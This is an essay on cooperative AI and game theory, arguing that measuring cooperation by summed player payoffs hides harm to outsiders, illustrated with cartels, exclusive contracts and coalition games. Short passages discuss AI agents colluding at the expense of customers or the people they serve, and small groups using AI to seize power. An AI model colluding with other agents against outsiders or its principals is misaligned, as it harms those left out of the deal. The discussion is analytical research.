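# Cooperation among AI agents that harms people outside the game

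## Whose payoff counts when agents cooperate

Cooperative AI is a field that studies how machines, people and organisations can work together for mutual benefit, and how to build AI agents that are good at it. Researchers usually measure success with a method from game theory, adding up what each of the cooperating agents gains. That sum leaves out anyone who is affected by the agents' decisions but takes no part in them. If two agents reach a deal that is excellent for both but bad for a customer or a neighbour, the sum still rises.

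### Games, players and payoffs

In game theory, a game is a model of a situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants, called players, can be people, firms, states or computer programs, as long as they have choices to make within the model. Each combination of choices leads to an outcome, and each player's payoff is a number that is higher the better the outcome is by that player's own standards. A firm's payoff might be its profit. For a software agent that learns by trial and error, the payoff is the reward that its designers programmed. An outsider is someone who is affected by the players' choices but has no move in the game, and whose payoff is not part of the players' objective.

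Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. Teammates who win or lose together have a pure common interest, while in chess one side's gain is the other's loss. Most situations fall in between. A buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price, so they are in a mixed-motive game. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's agenda, observes that pure conflict hardly exists once there are more than two players, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to cooperate, "if only against the third player". Unlike that third player, an outsider to the game cannot fight back, and its loss is left out when the players' payoffs are added up.

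The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the traditional story, which Dixit and Nalebuff retell in *Prisoners' Dilemma*, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can confess or keep silent. If the other suspect confesses, confessing avoids the especially harsh sentence for holding out alone. If the other keeps silent, confessing earns the lenient treatment given to a state's witness. Each suspect therefore does better by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

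Dafoe and colleagues explain that a conditional commitment would help the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. If one could bind himself to keep silent if and only if the other does, the other would prefer silence too. Playing the game repeatedly can have a similar effect, because betraying the other suspect in one round then leads to a worse outcome in later rounds. More information would not help, since the suspects already know everything relevant about the game. Talking beforehand would not help either, because each would still gain by breaking a promise of silence.

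In the prisoner's dilemma, "cooperation" means that two suspects thwart the police by staying silent. If they are guilty, the victim of their crime and the public also have an interest in the result, but neither is a player. The standard analysis therefore treats mutual silence as the good outcome.

### Why researchers add up the payoffs

When a single agent learns a task, its total reward is a natural measure of how well it is doing. A group of agents whose interests partly conflict has no such measure, because one agent's reward may rise while another's falls. To address this, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a study of simulated agents that share a limited resource, introduced four measures of how a group fares. Three tracked how equally the agents shared the rewards, how late in the run they were still collecting them, and how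 rarely they disabled each other. The fourth, the "utilitarian metric", was the sum of all the agents' rewards, averaged over time.

Stripped of the averaging, this sum is the joint payoff:

$$U = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n$$

where $R_1$ is the total reward of player 1, and so on up to player $n$. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) used the same measure and also called it the "collective return". By the time of *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), the unweighted sum was common in the literature.

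The sum of the agents' payoffs is a useful measure in social dilemmas, which are situations where the group does better each time a member cooperates, a member may still do better for itself by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The sum rises whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, so it directly measures how far the group has escaped the dilemma.

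Judging cooperation by its outcomes also solves a practical problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single move that an observer can count. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that real dilemmas stretch over time, and that cooperativeness is a property of a whole course of behaviour. Their agents gathered fruit or hunted in packs. No single action in those games counts as cooperating, so researchers have to judge whether the agents cooperated largely by the results.

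A measure of success easily becomes a target for training. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments for social dilemmas, includes agents that learn from their individual rewards and agents that learn from a common reward. Agents with a common reward each try to improve the group's result, and an effect on anyone outside the group doesn't change what they learn unless it also causes a gain or loss for the group.

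Adding up the players' payoffs is reasonable in the games for which researchers devised the measure, because the agents in a simulated commons are the only beings in it and the sum leaves nobody out. It becomes a problem when applied to agents that act in a world with other people. Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as research that helps individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare, and they add that the problem is fairly well defined "for any given situation and set of agents". That is right, but somebody has to choose which agents to include. They also distinguish the perspective of an individual trying to cooperate from that of a social planner, who looks after a whole population. The planner's view is wider, but it still covers only the population that interacts, which may not include everyone who bears the consequences.

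### Two sellers and their customers

Suppose two bakeries on the same street sell similar bread. Either could take most of the other's customers by charging slightly less, so one cuts its price, the other does the same, and soon both earn very little. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each bakery earns more by undercutting the other, whatever the other charges, but both would earn more if neither did.

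Now suppose that they stop. Perhaps they shook hands on it, or perhaps each has learned that a price cut brings retaliation within the week. Either way they have solved their dilemma. The joint payoff is up, and a researcher who scored the two bakers as players would record a success. Their customers pay for it. Some pay more for the same loaf and others go without, but the customers have no move in the game between the bakers, and their money enters the sum only as the bakers' gain. (The result does not depend on the story; a small numerical model with two firms gives the same one.)

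Economists have long considered buyers as well as sellers when judging this game. The textbook chapter CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand* describes a market in which a cartel can keep prices high until a third firm enters. Each firm then does better by breaking the agreement and cutting its price, so the cartel collapses. This failure to cooperate leaves all three firms earning less than they could have earned together, but CORE Econ notes that one may still judge it the better outcome because consumers benefit.

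The harm to the bakers' customers is an externality, an effect on someone who took no part in the action or agreement that caused it. The usual example is factory smoke, which is a side effect of an otherwise innocent plan. The bakers' case is more awkward because their extra profit comes from the harm to customers.

### How the field came to list collusion as a failure

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this problem at the start of their Cooperative AI programme, listing harm to those "excluded from the cooperating set" among its possible downsides. Their examples include criminals who use reputation systems on the dark web, bidders who rig an auction, and countries whose greater internal unity endangers their rivals. They left open the question of when greater cooperative skill helps society on balance and when it does damage.

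Five years later the problem was part of the field's basic classification. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but still get in each other's way. To show how easily this happens, Hammond and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-3.5 extra training on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

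They use "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which at least one player could do better without making another worse off. They cite GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted, and markets are the standard case. The other two failures show up as a low joint payoff, because drivers who block an ambulance and villagers who empty a lake make themselves worse off. Colluding agents achieve their own objectives, so their joint payoff doesn't reveal the failure. Two bakers who have maximized their joint profit have left no gain unclaimed between them, so they are not even in conflict. An observer can see the failure only by counting someone whose payoff the joint total omits. Using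 the word "welfare" doesn't ensure that outsiders are counted, since Hammond and colleagues use it in one discussion for the extent to which a group of agents achieves its own objectives.

Others have adopted this classification. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) starts from it, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, in its call for research proposals, *Collusion*, asks for ways to detect and prevent "undesired cooperation". Exactly what makes cooperation undesired is still disputed.

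### A current benchmark that scores buyer and seller

Researchers have listed collusion as a risk, but some new tests still score cooperation the way earlier ones did. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which LLM agents (large language models that act in an environment, often through tools) bargain as buyers and sellers over online purchases, food deliveries, taxi rides and flats. Each agent has private preferences about the price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the speed of a delivery. The two sides exchange messages until they propose the same contract or run out of rounds.

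Price cancels out of the sum of the two sides' gains, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. Joint gains come from the other terms. For example, a tenant who cares a great deal about a long lease and a landlord who hardly minds can both gain by agreeing on one. The benchmark calculates the largest joint gain available, expresses each side's gain as a fraction of it, and defines the quality of the deal as four times the product of the two fractions. Quality reaches 1 only when the parties achieve the largest joint gain and split it evenly.

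A deal earns 10 points for being reached, up to 80 for quality and 10 for efficiency, and the total shrinks by 1% with each further round of talks. An even split of the full gain in the first round therefore scores 100, but if the buyer took nine tenths of the same gain, the score would be about 49. The score thus depends on how the two parties divide the gain, not just on its total size. A contract that leaves either party worse off than no deal is invalid.

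Current models do not do especially well. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the five that Liu and colleagues tested, averaged 42.3 out of 100. The models nearly always reached some agreement, but on average they missed between 33% and 43% of the possible joint gain.

AgenticPay's score counts the customer as a player, so it includes more people than a score for the bakers alone would, but it still leaves out anyone outside the deal. It has no payoff for the courier who has to hurry when a restaurant and a diner agree on a faster delivery, or for the neighbors when a landlord and a tenant settle the terms of a noisy flat. A small safety test in the same paper also covers only the two parties. A scripted buyer tried to slip outrageous clauses into the contract, and the sellers tested refused them. It would be unfair to fault a bargaining benchmark for not studying external harm, but a developer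 who trained agents to score 80 instead of 42 could not tell from the score whether the extra value was new or taken from someone outside the deal.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether the courier and the neighbours should have counted is a question about the welfare boundary, the line between those whose welfare an objective counts and those it leaves out. One answer is to count everyone affected. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) leans this way, suggesting that the welfare functions used for markets of AI agents could also weigh externalities and risks. A second answer is to let agents pursue their own side's gain but forbid them to harm outsiders, however profitable the harm. A third is to let outsiders take part in the bargaining, in person or through an agent that bargains for them. A view opposed to all three is that some cooperation at an outsider's expense is legitimate,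 as when workers organise against a much stronger employer.

People who agree that everyone affected should count can still disagree about whether making agents better at cooperating would do more good than harm. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) goes further and calls cooperation a necessary condition for lasting good outcomes in a world of many humans and many AIs. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong puts the opposing view bluntly: *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. On this view, wanted and unwanted cooperation have much the same structure, so it is hard to teach agents one without the other.

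Whose payoffs should count is largely a question of values. The dispute about cooperative skill depends much more on facts, such as whether the mechanisms that let strangers trust each other also strengthen criminal gangs, and whether AI agents that work well together harm the people they serve by doing so.

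## Writing harm to outsiders into the game

Arguing about either question requires a measure of how much an outsider loses when the players agree. The usual model of a game can provide one if we add a list of people who receive payoffs but make no choices.

### Players, outsiders and the total

Let $N$ be the set of players. Each player chooses an action, and $a$ stands for the full list of their choices. Player $i$ then receives the payoff $u_i(a)$. Let $M$ be the set of outsiders, and let $v_j(a)$ be the payoff of outsider $j$. The joint payoff $U$ is the same sum as before, and $W$ is the total for everyone affected:

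$$U(a) = \sum_{i \in N} u_i(a), \qquad W(a) = U(a) + \sum_{j \in M} v_j(a).$$

The harm to outsider $j$ is the difference between what $j$ would have had in some baseline situation $b$ and what $j$ gets under $a$:

$$h_j(a) = v_j(b) - v_j(a).$$

If this number is negative, the outsider has gained.

$U$ does not include the outsiders' payoffs. Changing every $v_j$ from a slight inconvenience to ruin would not change which actions maximise $U$. Agents that maximise $U$ will therefore take a harmful action whenever it earns the players even slightly more than a harmless one.

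An agreement that moves the players from $b$ to $a$ raises the total when their joint gain is larger than the outsiders' summed harm:

$$U(a) - U(b) > \sum_{j \in M} h_j(a).$$

This is bound to hold if the players gain and the outsiders, taken together, lose nothing. Two neighbours who clear a shared drain also keep the street dry. It can hold when outsiders lose, too, as long as the players gain more. (Adding payoffs across people assumes a common unit. In markets the unit is usually money, so a pound lost by a poor customer counts the same as a pound gained by a rich shareholder.)

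### Two firms and their customers in numbers

To put numbers on the bakers' agreement, suppose two firms sell an identical good. If they sell $Q$ units in total, the price is $100 - Q$, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm produces either 30 units or 22.5. When both produce 30, neither could earn more by changing only its own output, which economists call the Cournot equilibrium. The other option, 22.5, is half of the 45 units a monopolist would produce.

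If both firms make 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If both cut output to 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.5. If only one cuts output, it earns 843.75 and its rival earns 1,125. Like the bakers, the firms are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and producing less is the "cooperative" move.

The customers' payoff is the consumer surplus, which is the most each buyer would have paid for a unit minus the price, summed over all units sold. With this demand, it equals $Q^2/2$.

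| Output of the two firms | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 22.5 and 30 | 47.50 | 1,968.75 | 1,378.13 | 3,346.88 |
| 22.5 and 22.5 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.50 | 3,037.50 |

Ranking the three outcomes by joint profit gives the reverse of ranking them by the total. When the firms move from rivalry to mutual cooperation, they gain 225 and their customers lose 787.5, so the total falls by 562.5. If one firm then cheats on the other, the total rises by about 309.

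Most of the customers' loss goes to the firms. Customers pay 15 more on each of the 45 units they still buy, which comes to 675. They lose the other 112.5 on the 15 units they no longer buy. The firms also lose a profit of 30 on each of those 15 units, or 450 in all, so their net gain is only 225. The 112.5 and the 450 together make up the fall in the total, which nobody receives. It is the amount by which customers valued the 15 unmade units above what they would have cost to make.

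The agreement could raise the total and still harm customers if cooperation also made the firms more efficient, but the saving would have to be very large. Suppose cooperation cut the cost of a unit from 10 to 2. The firms would then jointly sell 49 units at a price of 51 and earn 2,401, and the consumer surplus would be 1,200.5. The total would be 3,601.5, barely above its level under rivalry, and the customers would still be about 600 worse off.

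### Compared with what?

All these figures measure harm against a baseline of rivalry. That baseline is a natural choice for measuring what the agreement did, because the firms would have gone back to rivalry without the agreement. But other baselines are possible, and the amount of harm depends heavily on which one is used.

One alternative baseline is the status quo. If the firms have colluded for ten years, their customers lose nothing when the collusion continues, and a regulator who ends it takes 225 from the firms. Another is whatever the outsiders are entitled to. If customers have a right to buy at cost, the baseline is a surplus of 4,050, and they are 2,250 short even when the firms compete and 3,037.5 short when the firms collude. If instead the firms have a right to close down, the baseline is no market, and the cartel leaves its customers 1,012.5 better off.

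Each of these baselines has problems. Rivalry depends on someone's guess about what would have happened. The status quo favours whoever got there first. An entitlement has to come from law or morality, since it can't be derived from the payoffs. Players may also be able to shift the baseline. For example, a factory owner might threaten to pollute a stream, then accept money from the farmer downstream to leave it alone. The farmer is better off than if the owner had carried out the threat, but worse off than before it was made, when he had a clean stream without paying for it.

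Finding which of two outcomes has the higher $W$ doesn't require choosing a baseline, since the totals can be compared directly. But a rule that forbids harm to outsiders can't be applied without one, and neither can any definition of collusion that requires a victim.

### Losses through prices and direct damage

Economists also distinguish two ways harm reaches an outsider. A pecuniary externality works through prices. When a new bakery opens, the old baker loses trade because bread gets cheaper. A technological externality is direct damage regardless of prices, such as smoke that makes the neighbours cough.

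The distinction matters because a price change that hurts one person helps another, while nobody gains from the neighbour's cough. What the old baker loses on each loaf, his customers save. In a competitive market, where price is close to cost, a small change in price moves money between people and wastes almost nothing, so economists don't usually treat it as a reason to intervene.

Both kinds appear among the applications in *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999), which presents a general model of one party who makes deals with many others. In one application, a buyer acquires its competitors' capacity in order to raise the price, and any owner who refuses to sell profits from the rise. In another, a seller has a single object, perhaps a nuclear weapon, to sell to one of several nations. Every nation, including those that never bid, has a stake in who gets it.

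Harm through prices can destroy value as well as transfer it. The duopoly harms its customers only through the price, yet 562.5 in value is lost because the price was already above cost and the agreement raised it further. The people harmed also have little reason to care whether the harm reaches them through prices or some other way. Someone priced out of a medicine may be worse off than someone who lives with a little smoke. But a rule against ever making an outsider poorer through prices would forbid agents to open a bakery that competes with an existing one.

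The two kinds of harm can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that making each unit releases smoke that does 40 worth of damage to people living nearby. When the two firms cut output from 60 units to 45, they gain 225, the customers lose 787.5, and the neighbours are spared 600 of damage, so the total rises by 37.5. The cartel looks beneficial if only the firms are counted, harmful if the customers are added, and slightly beneficial once the neighbours are added too. Widening the welfare boundary only partway may therefore give a worse answer than not widening it.

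### What coalitions do to each other

The extended game describes each person's moves and payoffs. Cooperative game theory leaves out the individual moves and starts with what each group of players, called a coalition, could obtain if its members made a binding agreement. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, use the term for a group that can coordinate agreements among its own members while it deals noncooperatively with everyone else, which is a fair description of a cartel.

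The traditional tool is the characteristic function, which gives each coalition a single number, its worth. One number is enough if a coalition's worth doesn't depend on how the remaining players organise themselves. Often it does, and *N‐person games in partition function form* (Thrall and Lucas, 1963) proposed a more general tool, the partition function. It gives a coalition a separate worth for each partition (a way of dividing all the players into groups) that contains it.

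*Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) gives an example of a coalition that harms the player outside it. Three players earn 3 each if they all stay separate. If any two join forces, they earn 7 between them and the third gets nothing. If all three join, they earn 8 in total. A pair that merges therefore gains 1, but the player left out loses 3, and the total falls from 9 to 7.

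The same game is hard to write as a characteristic function, which gives each coalition a single value. A pair is worth 7 and the trio 8, but a single player is worth 3 or 0, depending on what the others do. As Montero explains, theorists usually settle this by assuming that a coalition expects either the worst or the best from the rest. If single players expect the worst, each is worth 0, and two who merge seem to create 7 from nothing. If they expect the best, each is worth 3, and a pair plus the remaining player seem to be worth 10 together, which no arrangement of the three can produce. Both assumptions leave out the 3 that the remaining player loses when the other two merge.

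Coalitions can also form against each other. In another of Montero's examples, four players start with 1 each. The first two to merge get 3 between them, and the other two drop to 0. When those two also merge, they get 1 between them, and the first pair's total falls to 1. Each pair gained when it merged, but the four players end up with half of what they started with.

A partition function takes much more work to write down than a characteristic function. Ten players can form 1,023 coalitions, so a characteristic function needs 1,023 numbers, but a partition function has to cover all 115,975 ways to divide the players into groups. Sroka, Dowell and colleagues (2009) looked for other ways to represent such games in multi-agent systems, starting from each coalition's effect on the whole system.

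Even a partition function covers only the players it lists. Suppose the market above has a third identical firm, and each firm still chooses its own output. Each earns 506.25. If two of them merge, the market becomes a duopoly in which the merged firm and the remaining firm each earn 900. The remaining firm gains almost 394, while the merging pair loses about 112. A partition function includes these effects, but it omits the fall in customers' surplus from about 2,278 to 1,800 unless the customers are entered as an additional player who never acts. In the original two-firm market, adding that player would give 900 for each firm and 1,800 for the customers when everyone stands alone, and 2,025 for the pair and 1,012.5 for the customers once the firms join. As in the three-player example, the pair gains less than the player left out loses.

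Bargaining does not always prevent such losses. Ray and Vohra report that when coalitions affect one another, players can fail to reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no further gain for them to share, even if they know all the facts and can sign any contract. This contradicts a long-standing presumption in economics. They find that inefficient results are common when agreements are permanent, and that the freedom to renegotiate helps only under certain conditions. They note an exception for games with just two players, who will cooperate fully whenever that is better for both. When the two players are firms, full cooperation means forming a cartel, which harms their customers.

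### Contracts that suit everyone who signs

Economists have studied such agreements most closely in exclusive contracts, in which a buyer promises not to deal with a seller's rivals. American courts treated these contracts harshly for much of the twentieth century. *Module 8*, a set of teaching notes by Georgiadis, describes the objection that Chicago school economists raised in the 1950s. A monopolist who wants a buyer to give up a cheaper rival has to compensate her for the higher price she will pay. He can't afford to, because part of her loss is waste that goes to no one, which makes her loss larger than his profit. The same arithmetic applies to the duopoly, where firms that gain 225 could not buy the consent of customers who lose 787.5 (if anything, the customers could pay the firms to keep competing). But the argument works only if the person who loses from the contract is the one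 who has to sign it.

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published a model of a contract in which the party who loses does not sign. In the version in Georgiadis's notes, a buyer wants one unit of a good that is worth 1 to her. The established seller can make it for 1/2. A second seller may enter the market, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

Without a contract, the newcomer enters if its cost is below 1/2. It then wins the sale by charging 1/2, the established seller's cost. If its cost is higher, it stays out and the buyer pays the full 1. The buyer therefore gains 1/2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1/4. The established seller's expected profit is also 1/4, and the newcomer's is 1/8.

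*Entry Deterrence and Predation*, another set of lecture notes, gives the terms the established seller would choose, a price of 3/4 and a penalty of 1/2 for buying elsewhere. A newcomer must now charge no more than 1/4, because the buyer has to pay the penalty on top. It therefore enters only if its cost is below 1/4, and the chance of entry drops from one half to one quarter. The buyer pays 3/4 in all, whoever supplies her. She keeps 1/4, the same as her average without the contract, so she is willing to sign. The seller's expected profit rises to 5/16, because he collects a penalty of 1/2 when a newcomer enters and a margin of 1/4 when none does. The newcomer's expected profit falls from 1/8 to 1/32. The buyer and seller together gain 2/32 and the newcomer loses 3/32, so the total falls by 1/32.

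Why don't they pick a penalty that does no harm? Write $\Delta$ for the price that a newcomer has to meet, which is the contract price minus the penalty. The expected joint payoff of buyer and seller is

$$\Delta(1-\Delta) + (1-\Delta)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first part covers the case in which a newcomer supplies the good, which happens with probability $\Delta$, and the pair pay $\Delta$ for something worth 1. Otherwise, the established seller makes it for 1/2. The sum is largest at $\Delta = 1/4$, although the cheaper producer would always get the sale at $\Delta = 1/2$. The pair act like a single buyer who offers too little and so misses some purchases worth making. This waste occurs because they don't know the newcomer's cost. If they did, they could set $\Delta$ just above it and take nearly all of the newcomer's gain, and the cheaper producer would still make the good.

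The result can be challenged, mainly because it requires the pair to be able to stick to their contract. Suppose a newcomer with a cost of 0.4 arrives and asks for just under 1/2. Buyer and seller would both do better by waiving the penalty and splitting the saving. If the newcomer foresees this, it can ignore the contract. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirmed that renegotiation alone destroys the effect. They also found that the effect returns if the parties both renegotiate and invest, provided the newcomer has market power and a court cannot verify the seller's cost. *Exclusive dealing in decentralized markets* (2018) views penalties more favourably. It takes into account that a penalty makes entry less likely and so less worth taxing. In its model, buyer and seller include a penalty only if too many firms would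 otherwise enter, and the penalty then raises welfare, so a contract that causes an outsider a loss isn't necessarily wasteful.

The people who lose can also be other buyers. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, imagine a market of 100 customers in which a new seller needs at least 15 to survive. A monopolist who signs 86 of them to exclusive contracts leaves only 14, which keeps the new seller out. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no new seller, so she loses nothing by signing too and may do so without being paid.

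Georgiadis has a version with three buyers. The monopolist earns 9 from each buyer if no rival enters, each buyer loses 12 by paying his price, and a rival needs two free buyers to enter profitably. The monopolist can offer two of them slightly more than 12 each to sign. They accept, the rival stays out, and he takes in 27 from the three buyers and pays out about 24. The third buyer loses 12 and receives nothing. If he approaches the buyers one at a time, he doesn't need to pay them anything. The first buyer knows that if she refuses, he will profit by paying the other two to sign, so refusing gains her nothing. Once she has signed, the second is in the same position.

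Segal showed that many such cases have a common cause. One party, the proposer, makes public offers to many others. Let $x$ be the list of trades they agree on, $f(x)$ the proposer's own benefit, and $u_i(x)$ the benefit to partner $i$ before any payment. A partner will sign as long as signing is at least as good as refusing while everyone else signs. Write $r_i(x)$ for the payoff from refusing. The proposer can set the payments so that each partner gets exactly $r_i(x)$ and keep the rest, so the best plan is to maximise

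$$f(x) + \sum_i u_i(x) - \sum_i r_i(x).$$

The first two parts are the joint gain of everyone in the negotiation. If $r_i$ doesn't depend on what the others sign, the proposer can increase its profit only by increasing the joint gain, so the contracts are efficient for the group. If it does depend on that, the proposer can also profit by deliberately making refusal worse, because each buyer compares signing with refusing when the others have already signed. Segal finds, under fairly general conditions, that the parties sign too much when each signature hurts those who refuse, as with exclusive contracts, and too little when it helps them.

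A proposer who can use more elaborate contracts can avoid the waste. In Segal's best scheme, the proposer offers everyone an efficient trade and threatens anyone who refuses with the harshest available punishment. This maximizes the joint gain, but the partners may still all be worse off than if nobody had approached them.

"Efficient" in this model means efficient for those who take part in the contract, and Segal warns in a footnote that the word loses its moral appeal when final consumers are left out. In one of his examples, a manufacturer supplies two shops, the retail price is 1 minus the total quantity, and all costs are zero. The three businesses earn most if the shops sell 1/2 between them, say 1/4 each. If the manufacturer makes her offers in private, however, then once the first shop has bought its 1/4, she and the second shop do better by trading 3/8. The retail price drops from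 1/2 to 3/8, so the first shop earns less than it expected when it bought, and the joint profit of the three falls from 16/64 to 15/64. Shoppers gain more than four times what the three businesses lose.

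## The case that better cooperation benefits most people

The duopoly and the exclusive contracts harm outsiders more than they benefit the people who agree to them, but these examples don't show how common such agreements are. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that useful agreements outweigh harmful ones when gains in cooperative skill are large and widely shared. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

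The hypothesis is about skill at cooperating, not kindness. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Allan Dafoe said that he would want an AI system bargaining for him to be a faithful delegate rather than nice. Any benefit to outsiders therefore can't depend on the agents' goodwill towards them. The hypothesis also doesn't cover a world where only a few people or firms have this skill.

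### Direct gains and indirect losses

By definition, people who cooperate better make themselves better off. Dafoe and colleagues call any harm to others a second-order effect. They think that when many people get better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often outweigh such harm. Everyday life offers some support for this. Two coworkers who share a car or swap shifts barely affect anyone else, and a person who loses from a few agreements between other people takes part in many more.

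In the interview, Dafoe compared cooperation to trade. Two people who start trading may drop their former suppliers, but he argued that trade eventually benefits almost everyone because each partner looks for their best role in the world economy.

"Second-order" describes the order of cause and effect. Second-order effects here can be large, unlike second-order terms in mathematics, which are usually small. The two firms in the duopoly gain 225 directly, and their customers lose 787.5, three and a half times as much.

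The argument is about averages. If extra skill leads to new agreements, the total benefit rises when the parties' average gain exceeds the outsiders' average loss. Only agreements that people wouldn't make without the extra skill count, and these may differ from the ones they already make. Colleagues can share a car without new technology, but cartels often collapse because their members can't trust each other. Better tools for trust might therefore lead to more new cartels than new car shares. They might also enable agreements on pandemics or disarmament, where Dafoe and colleagues see trillions of dollars or millions of lives at stake. Nobody has measured whether the benefits of agreements like these outweigh the harm from new cartels.

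The comparison with trade works best for losses that come through prices in a competitive market, where customers gain most of what the old supplier loses. It works less well for cartels and pollution. It also assumes that everyone has something to offer. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, gave the example of factory farming, in which people have become better at working together while animals, which can't negotiate, have suffered more. Dafoe accepted the example and thought humans might likewise be left behind if AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with people. He still considers the hypothesis "probably true".

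### Whether gains in coercion cancel out

Many cooperative skills also help with coercion, which means getting something through threats or force. An agent that understands what others want can also find their weak points, and one that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Dafoe and colleagues reply that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, just as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up, because an agent benefits from more skilled partners and so has a reason to help others learn.

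The cancellation works only if everyone's coercive strength grows in the same proportion. Suppose three people divide 90 in proportion to their strength. If each has a strength of 1, each gets 30, and doubling everyone's strength changes nothing. If only two of them double their strength, those two get 36 each and the third gets 18. The third person keeps his share only if his strength doubles too, and his rivals have no reason to help him do that. Similarly, two bakers who gain from each other's reliability have no reason to teach their customers to organise a boycott.

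Access to powerful AI may well be unequal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a very small group could seize power, for example if senior officials had superhuman capabilities that nobody else could use. Access can also change suddenly. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic gave European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and that Europe then lost that access.

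Even if gains in coercive power cancel out, that is less reassuring when coercion destroys things. If everyone's power to destroy doubles, nobody gains an advantage, but a fight can do twice the damage. Dafoe and colleagues say their argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive force they rely on deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much less aggressive towards each other. But deterrence requires a victim who can identify the attacker and strike back, which many outsiders can't do. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI makes cyberattacks stronger without strengthening defences equally, conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

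### The argument from history

Dafoe and colleagues also draw on biology and history. Simple cells gave rise to complex cells, single cells to bodies, and individuals to colonies. Tribes gave way to cities and then to larger, more cohesive states. At each step, a larger cooperative structure seems to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones. This growth can also turn outsiders into members. For instance, two villages that share a government have less reason to raid each other.

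We mostly see the structures that survived. Failed alliances and colonies ruined by cheats leave fewer traces, so a list of successes can't show how often such ventures succeed. The same applies to nuclear deterrence, because few people would have survived its worst possible failure to record it.

Survival is also weak evidence of welfare. A state can conquer its neighbours and last for centuries while treating them badly. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think that competition between groups plausibly drove the major transitions in biological and cultural evolution. If so, cooperation within groups succeeded partly because it helped them defeat other groups.

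### Olson's account of small groups

The American economist Mancur Olson was less hopeful about who gains when people organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that when a benefit reaches every member of a group, including those who did nothing to obtain it, each member is tempted to leave the work to others. He argued that this problem is worse in large groups, so small groups organise more easily and can take from the rest.

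The duopoly fits this account. Suppose the two firms want a law to protect their agreement, and lobbying for it costs 100. Each firm gains 112.5 from the agreement, so either would pay the whole cost alone. Suppose also that the firms have 1,000 customers, who could block the law by spending 100 on a campaign against it. Blocking it would save them 787.5 in total but only about 0.79 each, so no customer would pay for the campaign alone. The firms get their law unless the customers find a way to share the cost.

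In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson applied the idea to whole countries. He used the term "distributional coalitions" for groups that seek a larger share of income for themselves rather than helping to produce more. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the example of steel producers who obtain restrictions that raise the price of steel. Other industries see their success and form their own lobbies, and the country's growth slows. If this is right, a country should grow quickly after a war or dictatorship has broken up such groups. Olson thought the rapid growth of Germany and Japan after the Second World War confirmed this.

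Later research has given Olson's thesis mixed support. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* found that industries dominated by fewer firms are more likely to have politically active associations, as he would predict. Other statistical work on business lobbying has found little connection between market structure and political activity. Unger and van Waarden (1999) dispute the historical account in *Interest associations and economic growth*, reporting that mergers had reduced the number of associations over time and that war had strengthened the coalitions and made them more comprehensive.

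The theory depends on what lobbying costs and what the winners get. *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that lobby against each other. In the model, larger groups are more effective if the cost of lobbying rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, even when members must divide the prize. If the cost equals the square of the effort, one person who puts in 100 units bears a cost of 10,000, while 100 people who put in one unit each bear a total cost of 100. If costs rise more slowly, larger groups can still have the advantage, provided enough of the prize is something all members can enjoy at once, such as clean air.

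A large group may not need elaborate organisation, either. Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* studies groups whose members' preferences are private. It finds that in a large group, a very simple voluntary scheme can work as well as the best possible system of honest communication.

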